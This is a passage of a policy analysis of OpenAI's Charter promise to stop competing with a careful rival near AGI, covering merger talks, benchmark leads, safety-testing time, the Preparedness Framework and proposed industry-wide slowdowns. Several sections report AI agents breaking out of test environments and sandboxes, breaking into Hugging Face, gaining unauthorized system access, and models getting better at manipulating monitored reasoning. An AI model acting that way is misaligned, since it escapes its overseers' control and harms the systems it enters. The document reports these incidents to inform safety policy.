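The memorandum requires the PBC to report publicly on its mission at least once a year. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to use the first report to confirm that it was still committed to the promise and to describe its preparations. OpenAI could do this without naming any rival, by explaining who estimates other developers' chances of building AGI, how often, and whether the Foundation or the PBC would decide when to stop competing.

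## Has the condition for stopping ever been met?

The condition has probably not been met, but OpenAI has become less able to dismiss the question. In November 2023 its board discussed merging with Anthropic, for reasons that had little to do with a race to AGI. In March 2026 an essay argued that OpenAI's rivals had met the condition, but its evidence was too weak to show that. By September 2026 OpenAI's president believed that AGI had arrived, which makes it hard to argue that OpenAI's closest rivals are still more than two years away from it. The main doubts now are whether any rival is ahead of OpenAI, and whether that rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious.

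### The merger talks of November 2023

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023 and spent the weekend looking for a replacement. Reuters' *OpenAI's board approached Anthropic CEO about top job and merger* (2023) reported, citing two people briefed on the matter, that the board had asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, about taking the job and possibly merging the two companies. Amodei declined both. Altman returned to OpenAI within days.

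Sutskever, who was on the board and had voted to dismiss Altman, later gave a fuller account under oath for Musk's lawsuit. According to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, Anthropic proposed to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. Sutskever didn't know whether Anthropic or Helen Toner, another director, had made the first contact. He joined a call with Amodei and other Anthropic leaders, who were excited about the idea but raised practical challenges. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal and gave no reason except that he did not want it. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. The talks lasted "extremely briefly" and ended because of practical obstacles that he could not name.

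Toner disputed part of this. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that she disagreed with Sutskever's memory of the other directors supporting a merger. In testimony played at the trial in May 2026, she called the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options" (Field and Lopatto, 2026). Both directors may be describing the same conversation fairly honestly, since someone who hated the idea could easily have taken a colleague's willingness to discuss it for support. Sutskever confirmed the talks in court that month, and Reuters reported that he was "not excited" about merging OpenAI with another company.

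The plan looked a little like the Charter's promise, since OpenAI would have stopped competing with a rival and joined it. But Sutskever did not mention the Charter when he described the talks, and neither did Toner in these remarks. The board had dismissed Altman because it did not trust him. Tasha McCauley, another director, testified that the board worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders, according to Piedmont Exedra. The directors then considered a merger because OpenAI seemed about to collapse. Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, an AI-generated summary of news coverage, reports that the whole executive team was threatening to resign.

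Toner reportedly also said that destroying the company could be consistent with the board's mission. This resembles the Charter's statement that OpenAI would count its mission as fulfilled if it helped others build safe AGI, but it is not a claim that Anthropic was about to build AGI first.

The facts of 2023 did not fit the condition either. OpenAI had begun the year well ahead of its rivals, and none of these accounts includes a forecast that Anthropic would probably have AGI by November 2025. The episode does show how hard a handover would be. Several directors were at least willing to discuss one, but the idea failed within days because Anthropic saw obstacles and OpenAI's staff wanted Altman back.

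### The argument of March 2026

The most direct attempt to apply the condition is an essay from March 2026, summarized in daily.dev's *Based on its own charter, OpenAI should surrender the race*. The essay notes that Altman's predicted date for AGI had moved closer, to roughly two years away, and that public rankings put OpenAI's flagship model, then GPT-5.4, behind models from Anthropic and Google. It concludes that OpenAI technically met its own condition and should stop competing. The essay uses this argument mainly to illustrate the gap between idealistic founding principles and economic incentives, but the reasoning is still worth checking.

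The first premise is flawed because the Charter's example is about a particular rival's chance of success, which Altman was not forecasting. Suppose he meant a 50% chance that *someone* would build AGI within two years. If three laboratories had equal and independent chances, p, then 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.5, and p would be about 21%. If the three always succeeded or failed together, each would have a 50% chance. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, so a forecast for the whole industry does not put any one rival past the threshold.

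The argument is stronger if Altman meant that OpenAI itself would probably succeed within two years, because any rival at least as close to AGI would then probably succeed in that time too. But the essay would still need to show that Anthropic or Google was at least as close, and it relied on the rankings for that.

Chat rankings are poor evidence that the condition has been met. Stanford HAI's Arena figures for March 2026 put Anthropic 22 points ahead of OpenAI and Google 13 points ahead, which means people would prefer Anthropic's answer over OpenAI's about 53% of the time and Google's about 52%. These differences are small and mostly concern short exchanges. A model could give slightly more pleasant answers and still be worse at a month-long engineering project. xAI also ranked ahead of OpenAI, so anyone relying on the ranking would have had to justify which of the three rivals OpenAI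 should help.

A public chat ranking also leaves out unreleased models. In September, Curi and colleagues reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics.

In June, OpenAI made its own forecast. Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028, almost exactly two years after the essay, AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research alongside its staff. This is well short of AGI as the Charter defines it, because it covers only one kind of work and people would still be involved. But the forecast suggests that OpenAI's leaders expected very capable systems within the two-year period in the Charter's example.

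### OpenAI's claim that AGI has arrived

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. He left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, but added, "I think it might be about this model."

Asked about this at the launch, Brockman also said that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger for OpenAI, according to Android Authority. He was presumably referring to OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft, which once tied some of the companies' rights to AGI. The Charter's promise is separate from OpenAI's contracts and still depends on who comes close to AGI.

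If Brockman is right, OpenAI built AGI first, and no rival can now come close to building it "before we do". The promise would have expired without ever applying. That would be convenient for OpenAI, but it depends on a looser meaning of "AGI" than the Charter's, which requires systems that outperform people at *most* economically valuable work.

The Remote Labor Index is one of the more relevant tests of that. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid people to do, and measures how often their work is at least as good as the professional's. On 9 November, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for its new model, Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for GPT-6 Astra. Freelance projects are only a sample of valuable work, and a model might do better in accounting or programming, for example. But the result is hard to reconcile with the claim that Astra meets the Charter's definition.

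Brockman's belief matters even if he is wrong about Astra. Someone who thinks OpenAI has reached AGI, or very nearly, can hardly give a rival with a similarly capable model less than an even chance of reaching it in the next two years. So Anthropic probably passes the Charter's example threshold on the views of OpenAI's own president, and Google may too. People who think AGI is much further off would disagree, but OpenAI is the one that has to apply the test.

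### Who is ahead?

The lead among released models changed hands at least twice in 2026, depending on which tests one trusts. Anthropic was slightly ahead on Arena in March. In September the results favoured OpenAI. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the model scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems; 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar puzzles; and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, noted that Astra appeared to beat Anthropic's Claude Fable on most of the tests OpenAI had reported, although Fable 5 had no published score on ARC-AGI-3. Five days later, Friar (2026), in *The Work Now Within Reach*, called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", so OpenAI clearly did not think anyone was ahead of it.

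Two months later, Fable 5.2 scored almost twice as high as Astra on the Remote Labor Index. This is better evidence than the chat ranking because the gap is large and the tasks are closer to the Charter's definition. Astra's best scores were close to 100%, so those tests cannot measure how far another model might surpass it.

Progress on this index has been so fast that a 20-point gap amounts to between six and seven months. The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025, and the top score had since risen by about three points a month. Fable 5.2 was also about two months newer than Astra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 21%, the same as Astra, so the choice of model matters a lot even within one company.

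A lead of a few months is weak evidence of which laboratory will finish first. If two laboratories' arrival dates are independent and each is uncertain by a standard deviation of one year, a laboratory that expects to arrive six months earlier has about a 64% chance of winning. With a two-month lead, its chance is about 55%. The leader's chance could be higher if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, because an early lead might then grow. It could be lower if the other laboratory has a stronger model that it hasn't released.

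The vagueness of "before we do" matters most here. If the phrase means that a rival must come close while OpenAI is still some way off, no rival qualifies, because OpenAI is close too. If it means that a rival must be likely to finish first, Anthropic might have qualified in November, but OpenAI could reasonably have disputed that.

A rule that followed the latest test results would also be unworkable. OpenAI would have stopped competing in March, had grounds to restart in September, and stopped again in November. Negotiating a merger or moving thousands of staff could easily take longer than a rival's lead lasted. A sensible version would require a rival to stay ahead for some time on several kinds of work, and the public results from 2026 do not show any company doing that.

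### Does any laboratory deserve the help?

Anthropic is the obvious candidate. Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) notes that the company has long presented itself as the more responsible of the leading AI companies. In the 2023 talks, OpenAI's directors discussed making Amodei the head of OpenAI, which suggests they didn't think Anthropic's aims were bad. But Toner and McCauley have since left the board, and the current directors may think differently.

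The case against Anthropic became much more public on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing to build self-improving superintelligence. According to Fortune, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

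Coxon criticized the two companies for different reasons. He thought that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake for civilization. In his view, people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but believed they had to be first because nobody else would act responsibly. On this account, Anthropic is "safety-conscious" in the sense that it understands the stakes, but it is behaving in the way the Charter was supposed to prevent. This is an insider's general judgment, and his posts do not list particular safety tests that either company skipped.

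Some of his former colleagues agreed with him. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

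Hubinger's reply does not disqualify Anthropic by itself, and admitting the problem in public is probably a good sign. Anthropic's decisions count against it more. The Straits Times reported in *They're playing with our lives* (2026) that Anthropic had removed a pledge to halt developing its models if it failed to control their risks. So the rival with the best claim to OpenAI's help had dropped its own promise to stop. That summer, Anthropic had also announced that its models had broken out of their testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. It paused some evaluations while it added safeguards, and has since said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

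OpenAI could use all this to argue that Anthropic does not qualify. But it would have trouble holding a rival to a standard it does not meet itself. Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and it then paused parts of its frontier development. It also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than earlier models and called the decline serious, according to Axios. OpenAI did delay Astra for more safety testing after finding that the model might be able to attack well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance.

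Curi and colleagues quoted Pachocki's view that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. A more sensible test of whether a rival is "safety-conscious" is whether it would use the extra time well if OpenAI stopped competing with it. If the term required a solution to those problems, no developer would qualify, and OpenAI would have no obligation to help any of them. The promise would then be useless in the situation it was written for, because every developer is likely to fall short in a race without adequate precautions. It is uncertain whether Anthropic would use the time well. It says it will put safety first, but it is preparing to sell shares to the public and would still face competition from Google, xAI and Chinese developers.

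Coxon wanted the American laboratories to agree on their pace. He did not ask either OpenAI or Anthropic to step aside for the other. He thought preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on making models more capable.

For Anthropic, the rival with the strongest claim in late 2026, the evidence on each part of the condition is as follows:

| Part of the condition | Evidence for | Evidence against |
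|---|---|---|
| Close to AGI, for example a better-than-even chance within two years | Brockman believes OpenAI has reached AGI, and Anthropic's models are of similar ability; Fable 5.2 matched or beat professionals on 41.3% of freelance projects | It fell short on the other 58.7%; Altman's forecasts were not about Anthropic |
| "Before we do" | Slightly ahead on Arena in March; well ahead of Astra on freelance projects in November | Behind on most of the tests OpenAI reported in September; leads lasted only months; OpenAI had a stronger unreleased model |
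| Value-aligned | OpenAI's directors considered Amodei as chief executive in 2023; Coxon thought its staff understood the stakes | Coxon thought it was determined to get there first; it is preparing to sell shares to the public |
| Safety-conscious | It paused some evaluations after its models broke out; it says it will put safety before speed | It dropped its pledge to halt development; Hubinger says it has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence |

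## Has competing at the front bought more time for safety?

OpenAI could defend staying in the race by arguing that a developer in front can use part of its lead to take precautions. Its record partly supports this argument. In August 2026 it held back its model Astra while it strengthened safeguards, and in November it agreed to let outside assessors work inside the company. But its testing time had reportedly fallen from months to days as rivals caught up. It also reportedly never delivered the computing power it had promised for research on controlling superintelligence. And in 2025 it allowed itself to lower its safeguards if a rival released a dangerous system without comparable ones.

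### A rule for careless rivals

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy for models that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Since April 2025 it has covered three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" capability makes existing dangers significantly worse, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model with "Critical" capability creates a new kind of danger and needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI must halt development of such a model until it has specified those safeguards.

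OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) includes an exception under the heading "Marginal risk". If another leading developer builds or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI could "adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require in that capability area". It may do so only if it:

- rigorously confirms that this has happened;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
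- publicly acknowledges the change;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back up that claim.

OpenAI included the last condition "in order to avoid a race to the bottom on safety". OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), put the exception more briefly as "we may adjust our requirements" and mentioned only systems that a rival releases. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that line.

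A reasonable argument for the exception is that strict refusals by OpenAI's model will protect few people if attackers can already use an unguarded model to design a weapon. But several developers could reason this way at once. Suppose a careless release raises the yearly chance of a catastrophe from 1% to 5%, and every other developer that loosens its safeguards adds 0.2 percentage points. Each could fairly call its own addition small, but five of them would bring the chance to 6%. A developer could also stay more protective than a rival with almost no safeguards and still have weak ones itself.

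OpenAI can also take rivals into account less visibly. Its Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, considers the baseline risk from other companies' models whenever it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. The conditions above do not apply to that judgment.

OpenAI does not appear to have announced any use of the exception. It was rewriting the framework in August 2026, so the wording may change.

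### How it compares with the Charter's promise

The exception and the stop-and-assist commitment both cover what OpenAI does when another developer moves ahead, and they point in different directions.

| | Stop-and-assist commitment, 2018 | Marginal risk exception, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| The rival | Value-aligned and safety-conscious | Lacks comparable safeguards |
| What it has done | Come close to building AGI first | Built or released a High or Critical system |
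| OpenAI's response | Stop competing and help | Possibly lower its own safeguards in that area |
| Strength | A commitment | An option |
| Public notice | Not required | Required |

Someone could sensibly support both OpenAI's 2018 promise to stop competing and its later calls to win a race with China, because they concern different rivals. Withdrawing gives a careful leader more time for precautions, but it might simply let a careless one win.

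Still, a careless rival is a likely cause of the race that the Charter warned about, and the Charter has no instruction for that case. In 2025 OpenAI adopted one that allows it to be less cautious. It could instead have kept its safety requirements fixed whatever its rivals did, even if it lost customers.

Some rivals could also fall under both rules. If a company had strong protections against hacking but weak ones against biological misuse, OpenAI could consider it safety-conscious overall and still find its safeguards inadequate in one area. OpenAI makes both judgments itself. The Charter already gave it a motive to judge rivals harshly, and the exception adds another, because a harsh judgment may also let it loosen its own safeguards. It would have to justify loosening them in public, but would not have to justify continuing to compete.

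### From months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time it allowed for safety tests. In The Decoder's summary, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the new model o3. The newspaper had spoken to eight people, all OpenAI staff or outside testers, according to TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025).

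They also complained about OpenAI's testing. OpenAI had promised special tests for misuse, such as training a model further on biological data to see how much the model could help someone make a weapon, but it had reportedly done this only with older, less capable models. It also tested "checkpoints", versions of a model still in development, and a former technical employee called this bad practice.

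OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (Chivers, 2025) covered the report on 11 April. Four days later, OpenAI published its updated framework, which relied on automated tests to keep up with more frequent releases and reserved slower "deep dives" by experts for when they were needed.

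OpenAI has a point, since an automated test can cover more in an afternoon than a team of people can in a month. But outside experts need time to think of attacks that nobody has automated, and laboratory studies of whether a model helps people with biology can't be finished in a few days. Developers also need time to fix what testers find.

GPT-4 gives the defence some support. OpenAI was far ahead of its rivals when it released GPT-4 in early 2023, but its lead was much smaller by April 2025, so it did more testing when it had a bigger lead. Two models are not enough to show that the lead was the reason for the extra testing, especially as OpenAI now releases models more often.

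The Decoder lists Meta, Google and xAI as the competitors OpenAI wanted to keep pace with, and TechBriefly adds DeepSeek. Three of those four are American. If OpenAI shortened its testing because it had lost its lead, a national lead over China would not protect testing time from competition at home.

The complaint came up again in July 2026, when Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some testers said they were getting far less time with new models before release, while computing costs were rising.

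### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how to control superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited people familiar with the team's work who said it never received that computing power. Quartz reported that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that the team's budget never came close to 20%. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1–2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

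These figures all come from unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. OpenAI could have argued that most of the computing power was due later in the four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024, less than a year after making the promise.

The promise was also smaller than it sounds. If "secured" meant the 0.2 gigawatts of computing capacity OpenAI was using in 2023, the promised fifth was 0.04 gigawatts, about 2% of the capacity it had two years later.

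This is the strongest evidence against the defence, because in 2023 OpenAI was well ahead, had a public plan to use some of its resources for safety research, and controlled the computing power the plan needed.

### The Astra delay

OpenAI's best evidence that competing has bought time for safety is its August 2026 statement that it was pausing some of its work on a model called Astra. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading laboratory slowing a model specifically because of hacking risks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the pause to the attack on Hugging Face and to early evidence that Astra might have Critical hacking ability. The company said it was securing its research systems, monitoring more of its models' written reasoning and doing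 more alignment research.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated Astra as the company's first Critical model and required stronger safeguards. OpenAI released the model two days later.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. That resembles the share OpenAI promised its Superalignment team in 2023, but monitoring catches bad behaviour by models that already exist, while the team was supposed to find ways to control much more capable ones.

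OpenAI released Astra to the public 24 days after Axios reported the pause. That is about an eighth of the six-month lead over Chinese models that CAISI had estimated in June. The pause may have delayed the release by more or less than 24 days, because OpenAI did not say when it would otherwise have released the model.

It is also unclear whether OpenAI's lead made the delay possible. Its framework required it to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified the safeguards, and that rule would have applied even if OpenAI had been behind. The case does show that OpenAI would accept some delay once it had evidence of a particular danger.

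The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) explains that both sides agree that senior staff in separate groups now handle biological risks and hacking. OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. The work has therefore continued, and the dispute is mostly about whether the people doing it still count as one team.

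### Tests shared with rivals

A leading company may also cooperate more easily with its rivals on safety, because it has models and expertise to offer in return. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published results from testing each other's models. Each had given the other access to versions with fewer safeguards than customers got, so testers could see more of the models' underlying behaviour.

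One of the clearest differences between the models was how they handled questions they were unsure about. TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70% of these questions. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused far fewer but made things up much more often. Nicholas Carlini, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wanted to keep giving OpenAI's safety researchers access to Claude.

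The exercise closely resembles the joint safety work that Askell and colleagues recommended in 2019. It let each company check its models against tests it had not designed. But the models were already on sale, so neither company had to delay a release or give up any of its lead.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI founded with Anthropic, Google and Microsoft in 2023, is weaker evidence. The Preparedness Framework lists the Forum among the groups whose feedback OpenAI may use when deciding which dangers to track. OpenAI does not need the Forum's agreement to release a model.

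### Assessors inside OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, Altman promised independent assessors "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems, just after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Competition may have helped safety here whether or not either company had a lead, because neither wanted to look less careful.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations:

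| Assessor | What it will study | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some made public |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
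| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks, unpaid; no public results on internal-only models |

The assessors' access is narrower than Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* said that Transluce's access was not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that this kind of work had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme did not meet Altman's commitment.

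The assessors have some independence. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) called Apollo's right to explain the limits on its work essential. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Transluce will report which of its requests for access OpenAI refused. It cannot halt a release itself, but it will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee, which has that power.

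The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the pilots' most serious limit. A developer's lead consists largely of models it has not released, so the public will learn least about the systems for which extra time matters most. The pilots are also short, whereas GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommended continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

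### Measuring how a lead is spent

To show that it was spending its lead on safety, a developer would need to publish figures that outsiders could compare from one model to the next:

- when each model finished training, when testers received it and when the company released it;
- how much computing power and staff time went to safety, and what the company counted as safety;
- how long each safety delay lasted, what caused it and what the company changed as a result;
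- how far ahead the company thought it was at the time.

The last figure is necessary because a company might have tested a model just as carefully without a lead. Suppose it tests one model for three weeks when it is six months ahead of its rivals and another for three weeks when it is level with them. The lead has added no testing time. If the company had tested the first model for twelve weeks, the lead might have added nine.

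No leading laboratory appears to publish all of this regularly. In its framework, OpenAI promises to disclose the scope of its tests, the results and its reasons for releasing a major model, but not how long testers had or what share of its computing power went to safety. The 2023 promise and the monitoring overhead are both about 20%, but they measure different things, so they cannot be compared over time.

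METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) comes closer. The participating developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and private information about how they monitored AI inside their companies and how fast it was improving. METR could publish only the private information that the developers approved. It designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, and later rounds could compare testing times as leads grow and shrink, if the developers agree to release the dates.

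## How does a slowdown agreed by all differ from the Charter's promise?

In the Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with one suitable rival that was ahead of it, and to help that rival finish. In 2026 it proposed that all the leading developers, including whichever was ahead, slow down together when their models became too capable for the available safeguards. Nobody would have to help a competitor. This proposal addresses more of the danger, because one developer's withdrawal does little if several others keep racing. But it needs many more people to agree, and by the end of November OpenAI had not proposed a first limit, an inspector or a penalty.

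### An international body

In their June plan, Altman and Pachocki wrote that OpenAI had long wanted an international organisation to coordinate the leading AI projects. They thought coordination was becoming more important because the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape". The plan also listed an automated AI researcher first among OpenAI's goals. They expected that within a few years, AI systems that do AI research would determine the pace of progress. OpenAI was therefore working to speed up AI progress while wanting the world to be able to slow it. They argued that people would need such systems to make enough progress on alignment.

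Altman described the organisation in more detail in the Financial Times on 1 July. According to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026), he wanted a US-led forum that would set standards, analyse risks impartially and guard against commercial pressures that can lead to "unsafe racing". He gave aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency as models.

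Countries and companies that joined the forum and followed its rules would get access to the technology. In March 2025, OpenAI had wanted to deny democratic AI to China and its closest partners whatever they did. Altman may not have meant the July offer to include China, though OpenAI had supported Chinese membership of a global body in May.

### Waiting for monitoring to catch up

Pachocki's September essay was more specific about when developers should slow down. He argued that voluntary safety policies, such as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, should become "widely mandated safety bars for continued development", which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. Until then, he wrote, OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed".

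Pachocki was particularly worried about monitoring. OpenAI relies heavily on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work, and this was becoming less reliable. The models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems. They are also getting better at manipulating it, and they can do more without writing anything down. Pachocki thought the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly was that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI, but he did not accept this as an excuse for recklessness.

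*OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Altman told staff that week that OpenAI was considering slowing its most advanced work, perhaps together with other laboratories, though he didn't know whether they would all agree. On 11 September, Altman told Fortune that he did not think developers could push capabilities much further without more progress on monitoring and alignment. By that standard, they already had reason to slow down. Two days later he endorsed "pacing", the term that Anthropic's Dario Amodei was using. *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that he expected pacing to have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile.

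Altman set a much stricter standard at the UN Security Council on 23 September. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he said no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model unless they could make a strong case that it would stay under human control. This rule would apply to OpenAI even if it had no rivals, whereas the Charter's promise applies only when another project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Taken literally, the rule might stop all frontier training, since it is hard to see how any developer could currently show that the risk is below 0.1%.

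### A one-page agreement with China

Altman also suggested that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping could agree on shared standards and testing. He said in the Fortune interview that the agreement could fit on one page (Ma, 2026, *Trump and Xi Jinping would both win the Nobel Peace Prize*). It would set rules on development, testing and monitoring that both countries had to meet before anyone proceeded. The two governments or an international body would check that neither country broke the rules or pulled far ahead. A ban on AI that continuously improves itself would probably not be enough.

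He accepted that each country had reason to fear the other getting superintelligence first, but added that "neither of us should be taking loss-of-control risk" to win. In his 2024 op-ed he had described a choice between democratic and authoritarian control of AI. Now he was also describing an outcome in which neither side has control. That possibility gives both governments a reason to cooperate even if they remain rivals.

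OpenAI still wanted the United States to lead the work on standards. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Calls For US To Take Lead in Global Efforts* (2026) covered that request on 22 September, the day before Altman spoke at the UN Security Council. There he asked for common standards that would let countries compare evidence and verify compliance. He also wanted rapid reporting of incidents and secure channels between governments, infrastructure operators and technical experts.

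### Limits on superintelligence

In their 30 November post, Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin quotes them as saying that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up humanity's control over its future. They thought every frontier laboratory should be willing to make the same commitment.

*OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026) quotes their warning that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it was vastly beyond human understanding. Under the Charter, OpenAI would help a careful and well-meaning project to finish, but on the November view even that project should stop at the limit until people can monitor what it has built.

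OpenAI still saw benefits in competition, writing in the post that it drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. Developers would therefore keep competing below the limit.

OpenAI suggested measuring capability with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Pachocki had argued for this on 22 November. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over many pieces of text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the right piece a 50% chance would score 0.69. Tencent Technology's *OpenAI又想叫暂停* (2026) lists the scores that Pachocki published and the abilities he linked to them. The percentages below assume natural logarithms and are meant only to show the scale.

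| Log-perplexity | Equivalent fixed chance for the right piece | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4, which began to make good use of written reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Over 45% | Models from GPT-6 onwards |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Models began solving one hard mathematics problem after another |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities that Pachocki cannot yet foresee |

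A measured score is easier to agree on than the Charter's example, which requires a forecast of a rival's chance of success. But laboratories use different data, so their scores are hard to compare. Perplexity also doesn't reflect some of what models gain from later training and written reasoning, so a company could stay within a perplexity limit and still make its model much more capable. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures, because OpenAI calculated them on its own internal code.

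Publishing the scores gave OpenAI's competitors a clearer picture of its progress. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki acknowledging this but saying that shared safety measures were more urgent. This is a small example of OpenAI giving something up before its rivals had agreed to do the same.

### The events of that summer

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which made loss of control a practical problem for the company. The same month, 1,134 staff at AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter that Constantin lists among the earlier calls behind the November proposal. Coxon's resignation in September added to the pressure.

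That month, an AI agent escaped from the sandbox, or closed environment, meant to contain it during training. OpenAI says it then paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) attributed a separate slowdown in August to security and alignment concerns. Altman and Brockman used the September pause to argue for shared rules, so that careful laboratories would not fall behind careless ones. The pause also suggests that OpenAI will sometimes slow down without such rules, though the claim about its cost is OpenAI's own.

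These events help explain why OpenAI went, within a few months, from calling for an international body that might slow development "when needed" to proposing limits. They can't explain why it wanted such a body in the first place, because it began calling for one in May and June, before the break-in.

### What OpenAI still asked Washington for

OpenAI's policy agenda, published five days before the June plan, kept some of the company's 2025 requests but changed the terms. In 2025, companies that volunteered to work with the government would have received preemption of state laws. In June 2026, OpenAI supported preemption once Congress had created a comprehensive federal framework, and only for state laws on the same frontier safety risks. The framework would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. It would also have CAISI build up a system of independent assessors and monitor progress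 towards AI that improves itself.

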